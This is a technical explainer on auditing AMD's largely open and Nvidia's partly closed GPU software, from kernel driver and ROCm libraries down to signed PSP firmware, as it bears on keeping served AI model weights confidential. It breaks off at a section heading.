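# Auditing the GPU software that handles served AI weights: AMD's open stack and Nvidia's partly closed one

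## Where model weights meet GPU software, and what auditing it means

A trained AI model is, for practical purposes, a very large file of numbers called weights. Finding good values for them takes months of work and millions of dollars of computing, but using them afterwards is cheap. A server loads the file, takes in a user's text and calculates a reply. This process is called inference, or serving. Anyone who copies the weights can also serve the model, or retrain it for other purposes, without paying for the original training. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), which proposes a way to disguise weights in memory, describes the trained model as the entire product of many AI companies.

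AI models are mostly served on GPUs, chips that do many multiplications at once. The kernel driver, which runs in the operating system's core, controls the GPU and decides which program may reach which GPU memory. Applications load user-space libraries to use the GPU, and firmware runs on small processors inside it. AMD publishes the source code of its driver and most of its libraries, which it groups under the name ROCm. Nvidia publishes the source code of its kernel modules but keeps its CUDA libraries closed. Both companies ship GPU firmware without source code.

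AI developers have reason to care about both stacks. *AMD basically copy-pasted its OpenAI deal for Meta*, from The Decoder, says Nvidia has dominated the market almost unchallenged and mentions OpenAI as a buyer of its GPUs. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* adds SpaceXAI and Apple, the latter for the server side of Apple Intelligence. IT-Online's *AMD launches full-stack compute for agentic AI* (2026) reported in July that Anthropic planned to deploy up to 2 gigawatts of AMD's Instinct MI455X GPUs in Helios racks, which hold 72 each, and that OpenAI expected its own racks from the fourth quarter. By November, AMD claimed that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI ran models and other workloads on Helios, according to ABC Color's *AMD aumenta sus ingresos un 45 % en el tercer trimestre* (2026). Some of that may be testing, since in October AMD had described Meta's first Helios racks as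 still under test, with other Instinct GPUs in production there for training, ranking and recommendation.

### One block of weights, from disk to GPU

A matrix of 4,096 by 14,336 weights, a plausible size for part of one layer in a small language model, fills about 117 megabytes at two bytes per weight.

The weights start out encrypted in storage. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, treats the encrypted file as unreadable without the key, and so allows the owner to keep it in ordinary cloud storage. The storage service and the network software can copy the file without exposing the weights.

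A separate key management service holds the decryption key. In the paper's reference design, the serving program opens a secure channel to that service and sends it a new public key and an attestation. The attestation is a report, signed by the hardware, that identifies the loaded code. The service checks the report, encrypts the decryption key so that only the holder of the matching private key can open it, and sends it back. A simpler set-up would skip the report and give the key to any machine with the right credentials.

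Now the program decrypts the block into host memory, the ordinary memory attached to the CPU, where much more software could copy it without having to break any encryption. Every library in the serving program's process shares its memory, including the serving framework (often vLLM), the machine-learning library PyTorch beneath it, and the GPU vendor's user-space libraries beneath that. The operating system's kernel manages all memory and can read any of it, as can the GPU's kernel driver, which runs as part of the kernel with the same privileges. On a rented virtual machine, the hypervisor, which divides one physical computer among several tenants, could also copy the block.

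To copy the weights to the GPU, PyTorch next requests GPU memory from the vendor's runtime library. The library passes the request to the kernel driver through an ioctl, a system call that programs use to send requests to drivers. The driver allocates physical pages of GPU memory and records which program may access them. A copy engine on the GPU then transfers the weights over PCIe, the bus that connects the CPU and GPU.

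Firmware is also involved. The Linux kernel documentation's *AMDGPU DebugFS* explains that the CPU sends commands to the GPU by writing them into a ring buffer, a queue in memory. For engines that use queue descriptors, the driver writes the queue's addresses and settings into a small record, which the firmware uses to set up the hardware. In tests by Jain and colleagues, traffic during loading peaked at 6 gigabytes a second. At that rate, the example block would transfer in about a fiftieth of a second. A malicious driver could map the same pages into a second program's address space during or after the transfer, and the serving program would keep running as before.

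Once loaded into GPU memory, the block stays in place. GPU programs read it on every forward pass, the round of calculation behind each new piece of text, and never alter it. It therefore stays there unencrypted for as long as the service runs. PyTorch and vLLM place weights in large contiguous regions in the order of loading, so the whole example would fit in fewer than sixty neighbouring 2-megabyte pages. Jain and colleagues argue that this regularity lets a thief who can read GPU memory work out layer boundaries and matrix shapes from the raw bytes, without help from the serving software.

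A lot of code can read the weights in GPU memory. The GPU programs that do the multiplying come largely from the vendor's libraries and must read the weights to work. The driver has wider access. AMD's driver provides a debugging file, amdgpu_vram, which the Linux kernel documentation describes as giving "direct access to VRAM", the memory on the GPU. An operator can build a kernel without debugging files, but that only removes a convenient route for administrators, and the driver keeps the same access. Firmware runs below the driver. Another debugging file lists the version of each piece of firmware on the GPU, but an auditor can't tell from a version number what the code does with its access.

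Large models add one more layer of software that matters, the code that manages the links between GPUs. PCQuest's *AMD challenges Nvidia with new Instinct MI400 GPUs* explains that GPU memory has to hold both the weights and the cache of the conversation so far. The MI455X has 432 gigabytes of memory, so a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would need three of these GPUs for the weights alone. The owner has to spread the blocks of such a model over several GPUs.

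### Why encryption at rest stops helping

Encrypting stored files (encryption at rest) guards against the theft of a disk or cloud storage account. The weights must still be decrypted for the calculation, because ordinary multiplication needs their actual values. Homomorphic encryption could in principle avoid this by calculating on encrypted numbers, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in June 2025 that it was not mature enough for inference at the required scale and speed.

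Confidential computing, which uses hardware isolation and encryption meant to keep data from the machine's own operator, is the more practical remedy, and it removes some of the parties listed above. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system with Intel CPUs and Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs in which the hardware encrypts a virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor and the host operating system never hold. Traffic between CPU and GPU is also encrypted. According to Jain and colleagues, the weights remain plaintext inside GPU memory, behind access controls, because decrypting them at every read would take too long. They also write that most inference runs without confidential computing, and they blame a slowdown of roughly 10 to 20 percent.

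Even when an operator turns on confidential computing, the driver inside the protected virtual machine, the libraries and the GPU's firmware can still access the weights. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* covers part of this problem, and lists vulnerable inference code inside the protected machine, side channels and physical attacks among the threats that the company's confidential computing does not stop.

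Security engineers call what is left the trusted base, meaning all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the weights to stay secret. "Trusted" here means that the owner depends on these parts, whether or not anyone has checked them. CloakLM, for example, scrambles the layout of weights in GPU memory to protect them from outsiders, but it assumes that the serving machine's drivers, firmware and runtime are sound. Jain and colleagues say that an attacker who controls the host's operating system or the firmware can defeat any defence of this kind. An audit would have to establish that the drivers, firmware and runtime are sound.

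Firmware is the awkward part of the trusted base because the vendor signs it with a private key, and the chip checks that signature against a public key before running the code. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021) describes how this works in AMD's server CPUs. Code fixed in the chip loads a public key, and on earlier models this key validates both the security processor's operating system and the firmware that loads after it. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key approved this exact binary, but not that the code is safe or was built from any particular source code.

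### Four questions for an auditor

"Open source" is too coarse a description for judging this software. It helps to ask separately whether people other than the vendor can read the code, rebuild the same binary from it, show that this binary is the one running, and change the code.

In practice, an audit starts with reading the source code. AMD's kernel driver, amdgpu, is open source, so an outsider can search it for an ioctl that returns another program's memory or a debugging path left open by mistake. Some advisers consider this kind of scrutiny a requirement for the most dangerous models. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a report by the research institute RAND, *Securing AI Model Weights*, which calls for the code that handles such weights inside a protected environment to be prespecified, audited and signed.

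Processors run binaries, which a compiler produces from source code. An attacker who controls the machine that does the compiling can add a back door that appears nowhere in the source. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore treat assurance of the source and of the binary as separate tasks. For the binary, they prefer a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets the same binary, bit for bit. One party publishes its result, and others compile the source themselves and compare. Failing that, an analyst can reverse-engineer the binary and match it against the source with specialised tools.

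Operators can avoid this problem for code they may compile and load themselves. According to Nvidia's driver manual, the installer includes precompiled versions of its open kernel modules "as a convenience", and the manual also explains how to build them from source. An operator who does so no longer needs Nvidia's binary to match the published source. They still have to trust their own compiler, and the driver package still includes closed parts.

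Even if an auditor is satisfied with a binary, the server in a distant data centre may have loaded different code. Attestation is meant to detect such a mismatch. The device signs a report on the code it has loaded, and the owner compares the report with the expected values.

When someone finds a flaw, an operator who can change the code can patch the driver the same day or remove features that a serving machine never uses, such as the debugging files. Otherwise, the operator has to wait for the vendor.

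Nvidia argues that the parties to a deployment do not need unrestricted review of each other's proprietary code, because they can agree on signed artifacts, measured builds and attestation evidence. In the same document, it allows that high-assurance deployments may still want source review, a third-party audit or evidence from reproducible builds. This concession matters because attestation can establish that a machine runs known code, but somebody must first decide whether to trust that code with the weights. If the source is closed, they have to rely mostly on what the vendor says.

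### A small example: AMD's published SEV firmware

A yes to the reading question doesn't imply a yes to any of the others, as an example from AMD shows. The example involves a CPU, but AMD's GPUs have a similar arrangement. AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) encrypts the memory of virtual machines. Its firmware runs on the Platform Security Processor (PSP), a small processor within the chip that checks and loads firmware. AMD published the source of the SEV firmware for its fourth-generation EPYC server processors, codenamed Genoa.

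Outsiders can read the AMD source code. In the licence, AMD says it makes the code available for people "to assess", in an effort to increase transparency.

AMD states on its repository's front page that the source corresponds to firmware version 1.55.25, but nobody can confirm this by reading the source. Auditors would need to compile it and compare the result with an official binary, which the repository doesn't provide. They would have to extract one from the update files for a server's BIOS, the start-up software on its mainboard. *Insecure Until Proven Updated* (2019) reports doing this with earlier EPYC systems. By the third generation of AMD's Zen design, the SEV firmware in those files was encrypted, according to *One Glitch to Rule Them All*. Even with a readable binary, auditors would need the same compiler and settings that AMD used to produce an exact match.

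The repository also does not show which firmware a given server runs. On EPYC 9004 (Genoa) machines, SEV firmware updates arrive through BIOS updates, according to AMD's set-up guide. A later BIOS may carry a version newer than 1.55.25, in which case an audit of the published source would cover code the machine no longer uses.

The licence lets people modify the firmware to evaluate it on AMD's chips, though AMD accepts no contributions and does not commit to acting on feedback. But a modified copy also has to pass the signature check. *Insecure Until Proven Updated* confirmed that AMD's private key had signed both the PSP's operating system and the SEV firmware on the EPYC systems it examined. If Genoa works the same way, as seems likely, the processor will not run any version that AMD has not signed. Someone who found a flaw in the published source could write a fix, but would still have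 to send it to AMD and wait for a BIOS update.

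## What AMD publishes, from the kernel driver to the ROCm libraries

An auditor can do much more with AMD's GPU software than with its SEV firmware. Most of the GPU software is open source, and an operator can modify, compile and run it without a signature from AMD.

AMD's *ROCm licenses* lists more than sixty components, with a repository and a licence for each. These matter most to a server that runs a model:

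| Layer | What it does | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| amdgpu, including amdkfd | The kernel driver; amdkfd is the part that handles computing rather than graphics | GPL 2.0 |
| ROCr runtime | Requests GPU memory and queues from the driver on a program's behalf | Illinois/NCSA |
| HIP and its implementation, CLR | The programming interface that PyTorch calls, similar in style to CUDA | MIT |
| AMD's fork of the LLVM compiler | Translates GPU programs into machine code | Apache |
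| rocBLAS, hipBLASLt, MIOpen | Matrix multiplication and other neural-network operations | MIT |
| RCCL | Moves data between GPUs | Custom |

According to EESSI, a European project that distributes scientific software, HIP depends on the runtime and the compiler, and the runtime depends on the driver and the compiler. A back door in the compiler could therefore spread to every layer above the driver.

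The mathematics libraries, whose GPU programs read the weights, are slow to audit. AMD's GitHub listing gives the main language of their repository as assembly, which is close to raw machine instructions. RCCL has a legitimate reason to send data off a GPU, so an auditor would want to know exactly where it can send that data.

### GIM, the driver under the virtual machines

Cloud providers may add another kernel module, GIM (GPU-IOV Module), which runs on the host underneath the tenants' virtual machines. It uses SR-IOV, a standard that lets one physical device appear as several virtual ones, called virtual functions. According to AMD's *GIM* page, the module sets up the virtual functions, schedules GPU time among them and resets any that hang. A flaw in this code could expose one tenant's weights to another.

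AMD published the source code of GIM, its virtualization driver for Instinct GPUs, in April 2025. AMD's *GIM 8.0.0.K Release Note* is dated 21 April, and Slashdot's *AMD Publishes Open-Source GIM Driver For GPU Virtualization* reported the release three days later, quoting the Linux news site Phoronix. On 25 April the repository held only four commits, or recorded changes, so an auditor could read the finished code but not the history of its development.

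The first release supported only the MI300X, with one virtual function per GPU, so a provider couldn't yet use it to split a GPU among several tenants. AMD also listed as a known issue that the management call for clearing a virtual function's GPU memory did not clear it, which matters if that memory held weights. AMD's *Getting started with Virtualization* now also lists the MI210X, MI325X, MI350X, MI355X and one Radeon card. In 2025 Phoronix found no stated plan to move GIM into the mainline Linux kernel, and code outside the mainline doesn't get the review that amdgpu receives there.

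### What still ships without source

AMD's licence page names two components that come only as binaries, the ROCprof Trace Decoder and the AOCC CPU optimizations.

The entry for the decoder, which is part of the profiling tools, looks out of date. AMD's *Building ROCprof Compute Viewer from source* describes a build that downloads and compiles the decoder by default. The AOCC optimizations, which belong to AMD's compiler for CPU code, would then be the only named ROCm component without source. An operator doesn't need them to serve a model, but should check that nobody used them to compile the serving software.

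An earlier version of the list, AMD's *ROCm license*, named the AQL Profiler as binary-only, but AMD now publishes the source of AQLprofile under the MIT licence. AMD keeps its proprietary packages in a separate subdirectory of its download site, so an operator can exclude all of them at once.

The closed GPU firmware does not appear in the component table at all, though no AMD GPU runs without it.

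### One inference call through the source

To load and use the 117-megabyte block of weights, PyTorch calls HIP, HIP calls the ROCr runtime, and ROCr opens /dev/kfd, the device file for amdkfd. In a 2024 copy of the Linux kernel source, the function that handles this opening rejects 32-bit programs, creates a record for the calling program and attaches that record to the open file. It does not check who the user is, so the file permissions on /dev/kfd, which the operator controls, determine who can open it.

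According to a comment in the Linux kernel code that stores these records, each record belongs to a single address space. Separate programs therefore get separate records. An older version of the same file takes a lock before creating a record, which prevents two threads of one program from each creating one if they open the device at the same moment.

ROCr must then give the record a GPU address space, the set of page tables that translate a program's GPU addresses into physical memory. It does this by passing the driver a file descriptor (a number that stands for an open file) for the GPU's graphics device. The driver ties the record to that file and rejects later attempts to substitute another. amdgpu-userland's *Allocating and releasing GPU aware memory* warns that allocation fails with an error if a program skips this step.

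ROCr can now request memory, 117,440,512 bytes if it asks for exactly the size of the block. It passes flags with the request, and an auditor should check whether, for weights, these include the flag that makes GPU memory visible to the CPU. The driver allocates the memory and returns a handle, which combines the GPU's identifier with a number from the calling program's own record.

Much of the protection depends on the driver looking up a handle only in the calling program's own record. If a hostile program guesses the handle of the weight block, it gets one of its own buffers or an error. A reader can confirm this by checking each function that accepts a handle. The lower-level allocation code, which AMD also publishes, shows whether the driver wipes the memory before another program receives it.

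Allocated memory isn't usable until the driver maps it. ROCr passes the driver the memory's handle and a list of GPUs. The driver checks that the program has a record for each GPU before it adds the block to the program's page tables on that GPU. It then waits for the updates to finish and clears old cached translations. When a model is spread over several GPUs, this mapping gives one GPU access to memory on another. The reader can verify that the mapping call changes only the caller's page tables.

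The driver also lets programs share memory deliberately. An export call turns a buffer into a file descriptor, and a program that receives the descriptor can import the buffer and map it. Another program can't start this exchange by itself, because the serving program has to export the buffer and hand over the descriptor. But any library inside the serving process, including a malicious Python package, could make the same call, and the driver would treat it as a normal request.

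ROCr creates GPU queues for copying and for computation. The driver checks that the size of each queue's ring buffer is a power of two and that the supplied addresses are in the user-space range. It then returns the location of a doorbell, a hardware register that the program can map into its own memory.

From here on, the program doesn't go through the kernel to submit work. It writes a command into the ring buffer, such as one to run a hipBLASLt matrix multiplication on the block, then advances a pointer and writes to the doorbell. Gabbay's *amdkfd*, the original commit that defined these calls, describes the result as a "usermode queue". This makes submission fast, but it also means an auditor won't find kernel code that approves or rejects each command. Protection at this stage depends on the page tables the driver set up earlier, and on the hardware and firmware applying them correctly.

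The published source ends at the firmware. According to a comment in the queue code, starting with the GFX11 generation of GPUs, the driver must make the write pointers available to MES, a scheduler that runs as firmware, so that MES can find work on queues that aren't currently active. An auditor can check every address the driver passes to the firmware, but can't check from source that the firmware runs each queue with the right page tables or that it doesn't copy the block somewhere else.

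This trace also goes out of date as the driver changes. According to Linux kernel commit messages, AMD added a call in December 2025 that lets a program create a secondary process record on an open file. The 2024 reading relied on a rule of one record per address space, which no longer holds in the same form. Another change from the same day, listed in the kernel change log, restricts the debug-trap call to a program's primary record. An auditor who had approved the 2024 code would need to recheck the handle lookups, though the public log shows where to start.

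### Public review and internal trees

AMD developers post changes to the kernel driver on a public mailing list, amd-gfx, and collect accepted ones in a public branch called amd-staging-drm-next. AMD then sends them in batches to the maintainers of the kernel's graphics subsystem. Phoronix's *AMD Sends In More New GPU Hardware Enablement For Linux 7.4* (October 2026) describes one batch, which included fixes to GPU address spaces, MES and user queues, and updates to SR-IOV.

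Changes to AMD's kernel driver are reviewed in public, but not necessarily by anyone outside AMD. The kernel log records who wrote, reviewed and signed off each change, and in one recent amdkfd commit, everyone named has an AMD address. Outsiders do edit the driver's files. Kees Cook and Linus Torvalds both changed the file traced above in February 2026, but their edits were part of a kernel-wide clean-up of memory allocation calls, so they're weak evidence that anyone outside AMD had examined how the driver separates programs.

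AMD also publishes support for new hardware one block at a time, identifying each block by version number instead of product name. Phoronix could not tell which products the October batch was for. AMD's engineers presumably do much of this work internally before posting it.

The best-known complaint about that internal work came from George Hotz, the founder of tiny corp, who blogs as geohot. In 2023 he was trying to use AMD's gaming cards for machine learning, but the driver kept crashing. AMD sent him an archive of the unreleased ROCm 5.6 driver and asked him not to distribute it. That driver ran two test programs repeatedly on a pair of cards.

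In *A dive into the AMD driver workflow*, Hotz wrote that AMD had a public repository for the version of the driver it shipped with ROCm, but the last commit there dated from 19 April. He had built the driver from that repository before complaining, then learned that it matched the old 5.5 release. He also built a kernel from the public development branch, but ROCm's example programs would not run on it. He asked why AMD would "keep the real driver development workflow closed source".

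Hotz wanted a driver that worked, but his complaint also applies to security. Both versions of the kernel driver appeared to be open source, but the public code lagged behind the code AMD was giving users. Anyone who audited the repository that June would therefore have reviewed an out-of-date driver.

AMD has since moved much of ROCm's development into the open. In *ROCm™ on TheRock(s)*, a talk at the FOSDEM developer conference, JP Lehr (2026), who works on AMD's GPU compiler, described how AMD had consolidated the code into three large repositories and how outsiders could contribute. One of these, *rocm systems*, holds the runtime, HIP and the profilers. Another holds the mathematics libraries, and AMD's *ROCm Libraries* page calls it the "source of truth" for every library that has finished moving. For the compiler, AMD accepts only AMD-specific changes in its own fork. It sends all other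 contributions to the main LLVM project, where people from outside AMD also review the code.

The move caused some confusion about which source belonged to which release. In August 2025, a packager wrote on Debian's mailing list that AMD had made no official releases from the systems repository, and that he still didn't know exactly what one would look like. By November, AMD was still posting source archives in the old locations, but with problems for some projects, according to a message from Tom Rix on the Debian list. This confusion affects auditors as well as packagers, because an auditor needs to match a release precisely to its source.

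Tom's Hardware's *AMD releases open-source GIM driver aimed at GPU virtualization* credits pressure from tiny corp for GIM's release. But AMD's response was limited, because the driver came with four commits of history and had clearly been developed mostly in an internal tree.

### Building ROCm from source

An operator who doesn't want to run AMD's binaries can compile ROCm with *TheRock* (The HIP Environment and ROCm Kit), AMD's open build system. It covers HIP, the ROCm components and a version of PyTorch that uses them. AMD runs the project's automated tests in public and releases new builds nightly, but in June 2026 it still described the project as an early preview.

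To build ROCm 10.0.0 by AMD's documented procedure, an operator downloads the repository, installs the build tools, chooses which GPUs to support and which components to include, and then compiles. That choice helps security because a machine that only serves models can leave out parts it doesn't use, which makes the trusted base smaller.

AMD's *Build the ROCm Core SDK from source* recommends compiling the SDK only for custom builds or for contributing to ROCm, because the official packages are faster and easier to install. That advice is sensible for most users, but the owner of valuable weights may still prefer to compile to avoid depending on AMD's build machines.

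People outside AMD also build the stack. Debian and Fedora volunteers maintain their own packaging recipes, and in November 2025 a packager on the Debian list compared the two distributions' recipes for Composable Kernel, a library of machine-learning operations. Mika Laitio maintains the ROCm SDK Builder. Phoronix's *Unofficial ROCm SDK Builder Expanded To Support More GPUs* described it as supporting many consumer GPUs and Linux distributions that AMD's own releases didn't.

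These projects are decent evidence that the published source is complete enough to produce working software, but they can fall behind AMD's releases. Laitio's builder was still on the ROCm 6.1 series some time after AMD had moved to 6.3. An operator who relied on a build that old would have to find out which security fixes it lacked and add them by hand.

### What the right to change the code allows

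A cautious operator could remove more than the debugging files. The Linux kernel header that defines amdkfd's interface includes a checkpoint-and-restore feature, which lets tools save a program's GPU state and resume the program later. A saved copy would contain the weights. If a serving machine never needs this feature, the operator can compile a driver without it, and could also remove the export call if the serving software works without that call.

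The licences also allow people to port the driver to operating systems for which AMD doesn't offer it. *Locked, and Loaded!* (2026), a developer's diary hosted by the University of Waterloo's Computer Science Club, describes an attempt to bring ROCm to FreeBSD. The developer copied the amdkfd files from Linux 6.12 and, after the old build scripts failed with many errors, began adapting the ones for amdgpu.

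Tiny corp has gone much further by writing a replacement for amdgpu, amdkfd, ROCr and HIP. Its machine-learning framework, tinygrad, includes an AMD driver called AM, which runs as part of the application instead of in the kernel. tinygrad's *AM Driver* page tells users to unload amdgpu first. After that, they need only tinygrad to send work to the GPU.

Tinygrad is small enough for one person to read in full. In December 2025 it had 18,935 lines, including the drivers and its own compiler but not the tests (geohot, 2025, *Five years of tinygrad*). Hotz expected it to reach about 20,000 lines once it no longer depended on LLVM, but his team was only beginning to remove that dependency. Until they finish, an auditor has to count LLVM as well. By contrast, he puts ordinary LLM servers at "millions and millions of lines" with their dependencies. He gives no detailed count, but the gap is large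 enough that a rough figure is sufficient.

AM is simpler partly because it leaves out protections. It uses one queue for calculation, one for copying and a single set of page tables, and it places all the GPUs it controls in one address space. It has no equivalent of amdkfd's per-program records. That may be acceptable on a machine that runs one model for one owner, since no second program should be using the GPU, but it would be a serious weakness on a shared machine.

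Some features also call for a system without an IOMMU, the hardware that limits which parts of host memory a device can reach. An operator who turned off the IOMMU to use these features would expose the host's memory to the GPU and its firmware.

AM is also not a ready replacement in the data centre. Its documentation covers only RDNA3 and RDNA4, the designs behind AMD's recent Radeon cards, not the Instinct GPUs that AI companies buy. Tiny corp has a contract with AMD to get the Instinct MI350X through a public training benchmark, but Hotz doesn't mention which driver the company will use.

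AM slightly reduces the role of firmware by bypassing the MES scheduler and connecting its compute queue directly to MEC, the GPU's compute command processor. But MEC runs its own firmware, and a full reset under AM still reloads all of the GPU's firmware. AMD's signed binaries can therefore still access the weights, even when the driver contains none of AMD's code.

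## AMD's signed firmware and the processor that checks it

Every recent AMD GPU has its own PSP, separate from the one in the server's CPU. Phoronix's *PSP 14.0 & Other New AMD Graphics IP Enablement Continues For Linux* describes the PSP as validating firmware and handling other low-level security tasks. Firmware for the GPU's other processors passes through the PSP before it runs, so anyone who relies on that firmware also relies on the PSP.

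AMD keeps the GPU's PSP code closed, but the driver code that sends files and commands to the PSP is public. Huang wrote that code, which is in *amdgpu_psp.c*. OpenBSD, another operating system, keeps a copy that is somewhat behind the Linux version but already covers the MI300 series.

### From power-on to a running GPU

When the GPU powers on, the PSP first runs boot code that AMD builds into the chip and nobody can change. AMD hasn't published this code for its GPUs. On AMD's server CPUs, the fixed code loads a public key for checking later stages, as *One Glitch to Rule Them All* describes. The GPU version presumably does much the same, reading a bootloader from the card's flash chip and running it after checking AMD's signature.

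The driver starts after the PSP has begun running code. It includes a function that waits until the PSP's bootloader is ready, and it can't affect anything the PSP ran before that point.

The driver then takes the PSP's remaining software from firmware files on the server's disk. It copies each component into a one-megabyte buffer and tells the bootloader to load it. The first component is a key database. The second is labelled SPL and is apparently a table of minimum patch levels meant to stop people from loading old, vulnerable versions. The rest are a system driver, up to four more drivers and finally the PSP's operating system. One of the four is labelled as a debug driver, and the code loads it whenever the firmware package contains it. An auditor would want to know whether the packages for production GPUs contain it.

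Once the PSP's operating system is running, the driver creates a 4-kilobyte ring buffer to send commands to the PSP. The driver can then send the firmware for the rest of the GPU, but the PSP needs a safe place to put it.

The PSP copies firmware into the Trusted Memory Region, a reserved part of GPU memory that the hardware is supposed to keep the driver out of. If the firmware stayed in ordinary memory, a malicious driver could overwrite it after the signature check. On most GPUs, the driver reserves the region and sends the PSP its address and size. On PSP version 13.0.6, used in the MI300 series, the region exists from boot.

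The driver sends the remaining firmware one file at a time. For example, to load the file for MEC, the processor that reads commands from compute queues, the driver fills in a command called LOAD_IP_FW with the file's address, size and firmware type code. The PSP checks the file, copies it into the protected region and returns the new address. The command has no field for a signature or key, so whatever the PSP needs for the check must be in the file or already in the PSP.

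After this, the other processors can start. On many AMD GPUs, the driver sends one more command, and a controller called the RLC then starts the compute and graphics engines. Huang's code doesn't turn this feature on for the MI300 series, where the driver starts the engines itself.

The last files are the trusted applications, signed programs that run on the PSP. A server with several GPUs needs the one for XGMI, AMD's link between GPUs. The driver gives this application a list of the GPUs, each marked as allowed to share, and the application's code for handling the list is closed.

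Protected memory shields the firmware from the driver but doesn't stop the firmware from accessing the weights. The 117-megabyte block from the earlier example sits outside the protected region, in ordinary GPU memory. CIRCL's *CVE-2023-31317 (GCVE-0-2023-31317)* records a flaw in the PSP software of Radeon cards that could let an attacker read or write the protected region too.

### What the driver gets back

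For a firmware file, the PSP returns only a status number and an address to the driver. For a trusted application, it returns only a status number and a session number to use in later commands. It never returns a separate result for the signature check, the name of the key or a hash of the code it accepted.

Even the status number is unreliable. According to a comment in Huang's code, some versions of the PSP firmware leave a nonzero value in the status field when nothing has gone wrong. The driver on a physical machine therefore only writes a warning to the system log and carries on. It treats the command as failed if the PSP doesn't respond within a timeout of between 0.2 and 2 seconds. An operator who finds such a warning can't tell from the number alone whether the PSP rejected a file or the firmware left a nonzero value without an error.

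In response to another command, GET_FW_ATTESTATION, the PSP returns the address of a set of records about the loaded firmware. These records could help an operator, but the same closed software that loads the firmware also produces them.

When a tenant's rented virtual machine uses a virtual function of the GPU, the driver skips the whole sequence that loads the PSP's operating system, because the host has already done it. The driver also skips the power-management firmware and never requests attestation records. But it is stricter about firmware files that fail to load, stopping instead of logging a warning.

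Some settings that affect isolation also go through the PSP. To divide a GPU into partitions, the driver sends the PSP a partition mode and waits for a response. The driver can also have the PSP write certain hardware registers. An auditor can find every place where the driver makes these requests and check the values it sends, but only AMD can read the PSP's code to check that it configures the hardware correctly.

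### The closed firmware, piece by piece

Huang's code recognises 60 types of firmware file across all the GPUs it supports. Some hold settings instead of code, and no single GPU uses them all. These are the main pieces for a data-centre GPU such as the MI300X, with the newer MES scheduler for comparison:

| Firmware | What it does | Can it reach weights in GPU memory? |
|---|---|---|
| PSP operating system | Checks and loads other firmware, runs trusted applications | Very likely |
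| MEC, the compute command processor | Reads queues and starts GPU programs; on the MI300X, also decides which queues run | Yes |
| MES, the scheduler on GFX11 and later GPUs (not the MI300X) | Decides which queues run | Very likely |
| SDMA, the copy engines | Moves data between host memory and GPU memory | Yes |
| SMU, power management | Sets clock speeds and voltages | It can write to memory, but how widely is unclear |
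| RLC | Saves and restores engine settings, starts engines on some GPUs | Unclear |
| VCN, video and JPEG | Decodes and encodes video and images | Yes |
| XGMI trusted application | Sets up links between GPUs | Indirectly, by controlling which GPUs share memory |
| RAS trusted application | Handles hardware errors | It can use some shared memory, but how widely is unclear |

The clearest cases are the copy engines, which carry the weights into GPU memory, and MEC, which starts the programs that multiply them. The hardware might still restrict each one to the page tables of the program it is serving, but the firmware helps choose those page tables.

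The evidence for the PSP comes from how it exchanges files with the driver. Huang's code puts commands and firmware files in GPU memory or in host memory that the GPU can reach, and the PSP reads them from there. The PSP also writes to the protected region, which on a card with its own memory is in the same physical memory as the weights. Some hardware limit may keep the PSP out of the rest of that memory, but nothing in the driver suggests one.

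The power-management firmware has some route to memory, even though setting clock speeds has nothing to do with a model. GCVE (2026) describes a flaw in how this firmware exports tables of data to DRAM on Radeon cards. The JPEG engines are a stronger example. In a May bulletin that covers data-centre accelerators as well as graphics cards, AMD (2026) disclosed that poor isolation of these engines could let one virtual machine or process read and write another's data. The JPEG decoder can therefore matter to the secrecy of a language model's weights, even though the model doesn't need it.

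The trusted applications are smaller targets, at most one megabyte each, because the driver copies them through the same buffer as the PSP's own components. They can still have serious flaws. AMD (2025) described how a malformed argument to the RAS application on the Radeon 7000 series could let an attacker read or write shared memory.

An operator can leave out some of this firmware. The driver skips any missing file, and because the driver is open, an operator can also remove the code that starts the video engines. A server also has no use for the trusted applications for copy-protected displays, which the driver loads if the firmware package includes them. Leaving out a file only helps if the card's flash chip doesn't already hold a copy that starts by itself, and an operator would have to ask AMD whether it does.

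### What a signature shows

If AMD has kept its private key secret and the PSP's check works, the signature prevents a thief who breaks into the server, or a dishonest employee of the cloud provider, from replacing the MEC firmware with a version that copies weights to another program.

The signature check does not assess the quality of the code. In February, AMD (2026) disclosed that debug code was still active in released firmware for its video decoder, where an attacker could reach it with a malicious command. Because AMD had shipped that firmware itself, a signature check would have accepted it. An old version with a known flaw also keeps its valid signature, so the PSP needs a separate way to reject it, such as the patch-level table.

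The signature also doesn't connect a binary to any source code. In *amdgpu*, Limonciello added files for PSP version 14.0.5 to linux-firmware, the public collection from which Linux distributions take their firmware. His explanation reads only "From internal commit", followed by a 40-character identifier for a change in a repository that only AMD can open. An auditor might use the identifier as a starting point if AMD ever allowed an inspection of that repository under a confidentiality agreement.

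The linux-firmware maintainers don't review the code, and they could do little to review binaries anyway. Their rules are about licensing. Each submission must name a licence that allows redistribution, and someone at the company with authority over that licence must sign off. The maintainers would also like a changelog for the firmware "if it were possible".

The collection still helps in one way, by giving everyone the same files and a public history of when each one changed. If AMD signed a special version of MEC for one customer's servers, perhaps under pressure from a government, the customer could notice by comparing its hash with that of the public copy. This only works for firmware loaded from files on disk, because the contents of the card's flash chip reach customers by other routes.

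### Can an owner load modified firmware?

An operator should not be able to run modified firmware on a normal production GPU. The operator controls the disk and can put any file where the driver will find it, and the driver passes the file to the PSP without checking its signature. The PSP should then reject a modified file, because changing even one byte invalidates the signature and only AMD has the key to make a new one.

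If an auditor reverse-engineers the MEC firmware and finds a flaw, the operator can't patch it the way they could patch amdkfd. They can report it to AMD, work around it in the driver if the flaw allows that, or stop using the GPU.

A good argument for this restriction is that if owners could load their own firmware, so could an attacker who had taken over the host. The attacker could then read the weights from below the driver, where the owner would have great difficulty noticing. In principle, letting owners add their own signing key would avoid this problem, because the owner could sign an audited build and the PSP would reject everything else. But Huang's driver code has no command for adding such a key, and the key database also comes from AMD as a firmware file.

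### AMD's promise of 2024, and the published PSP code

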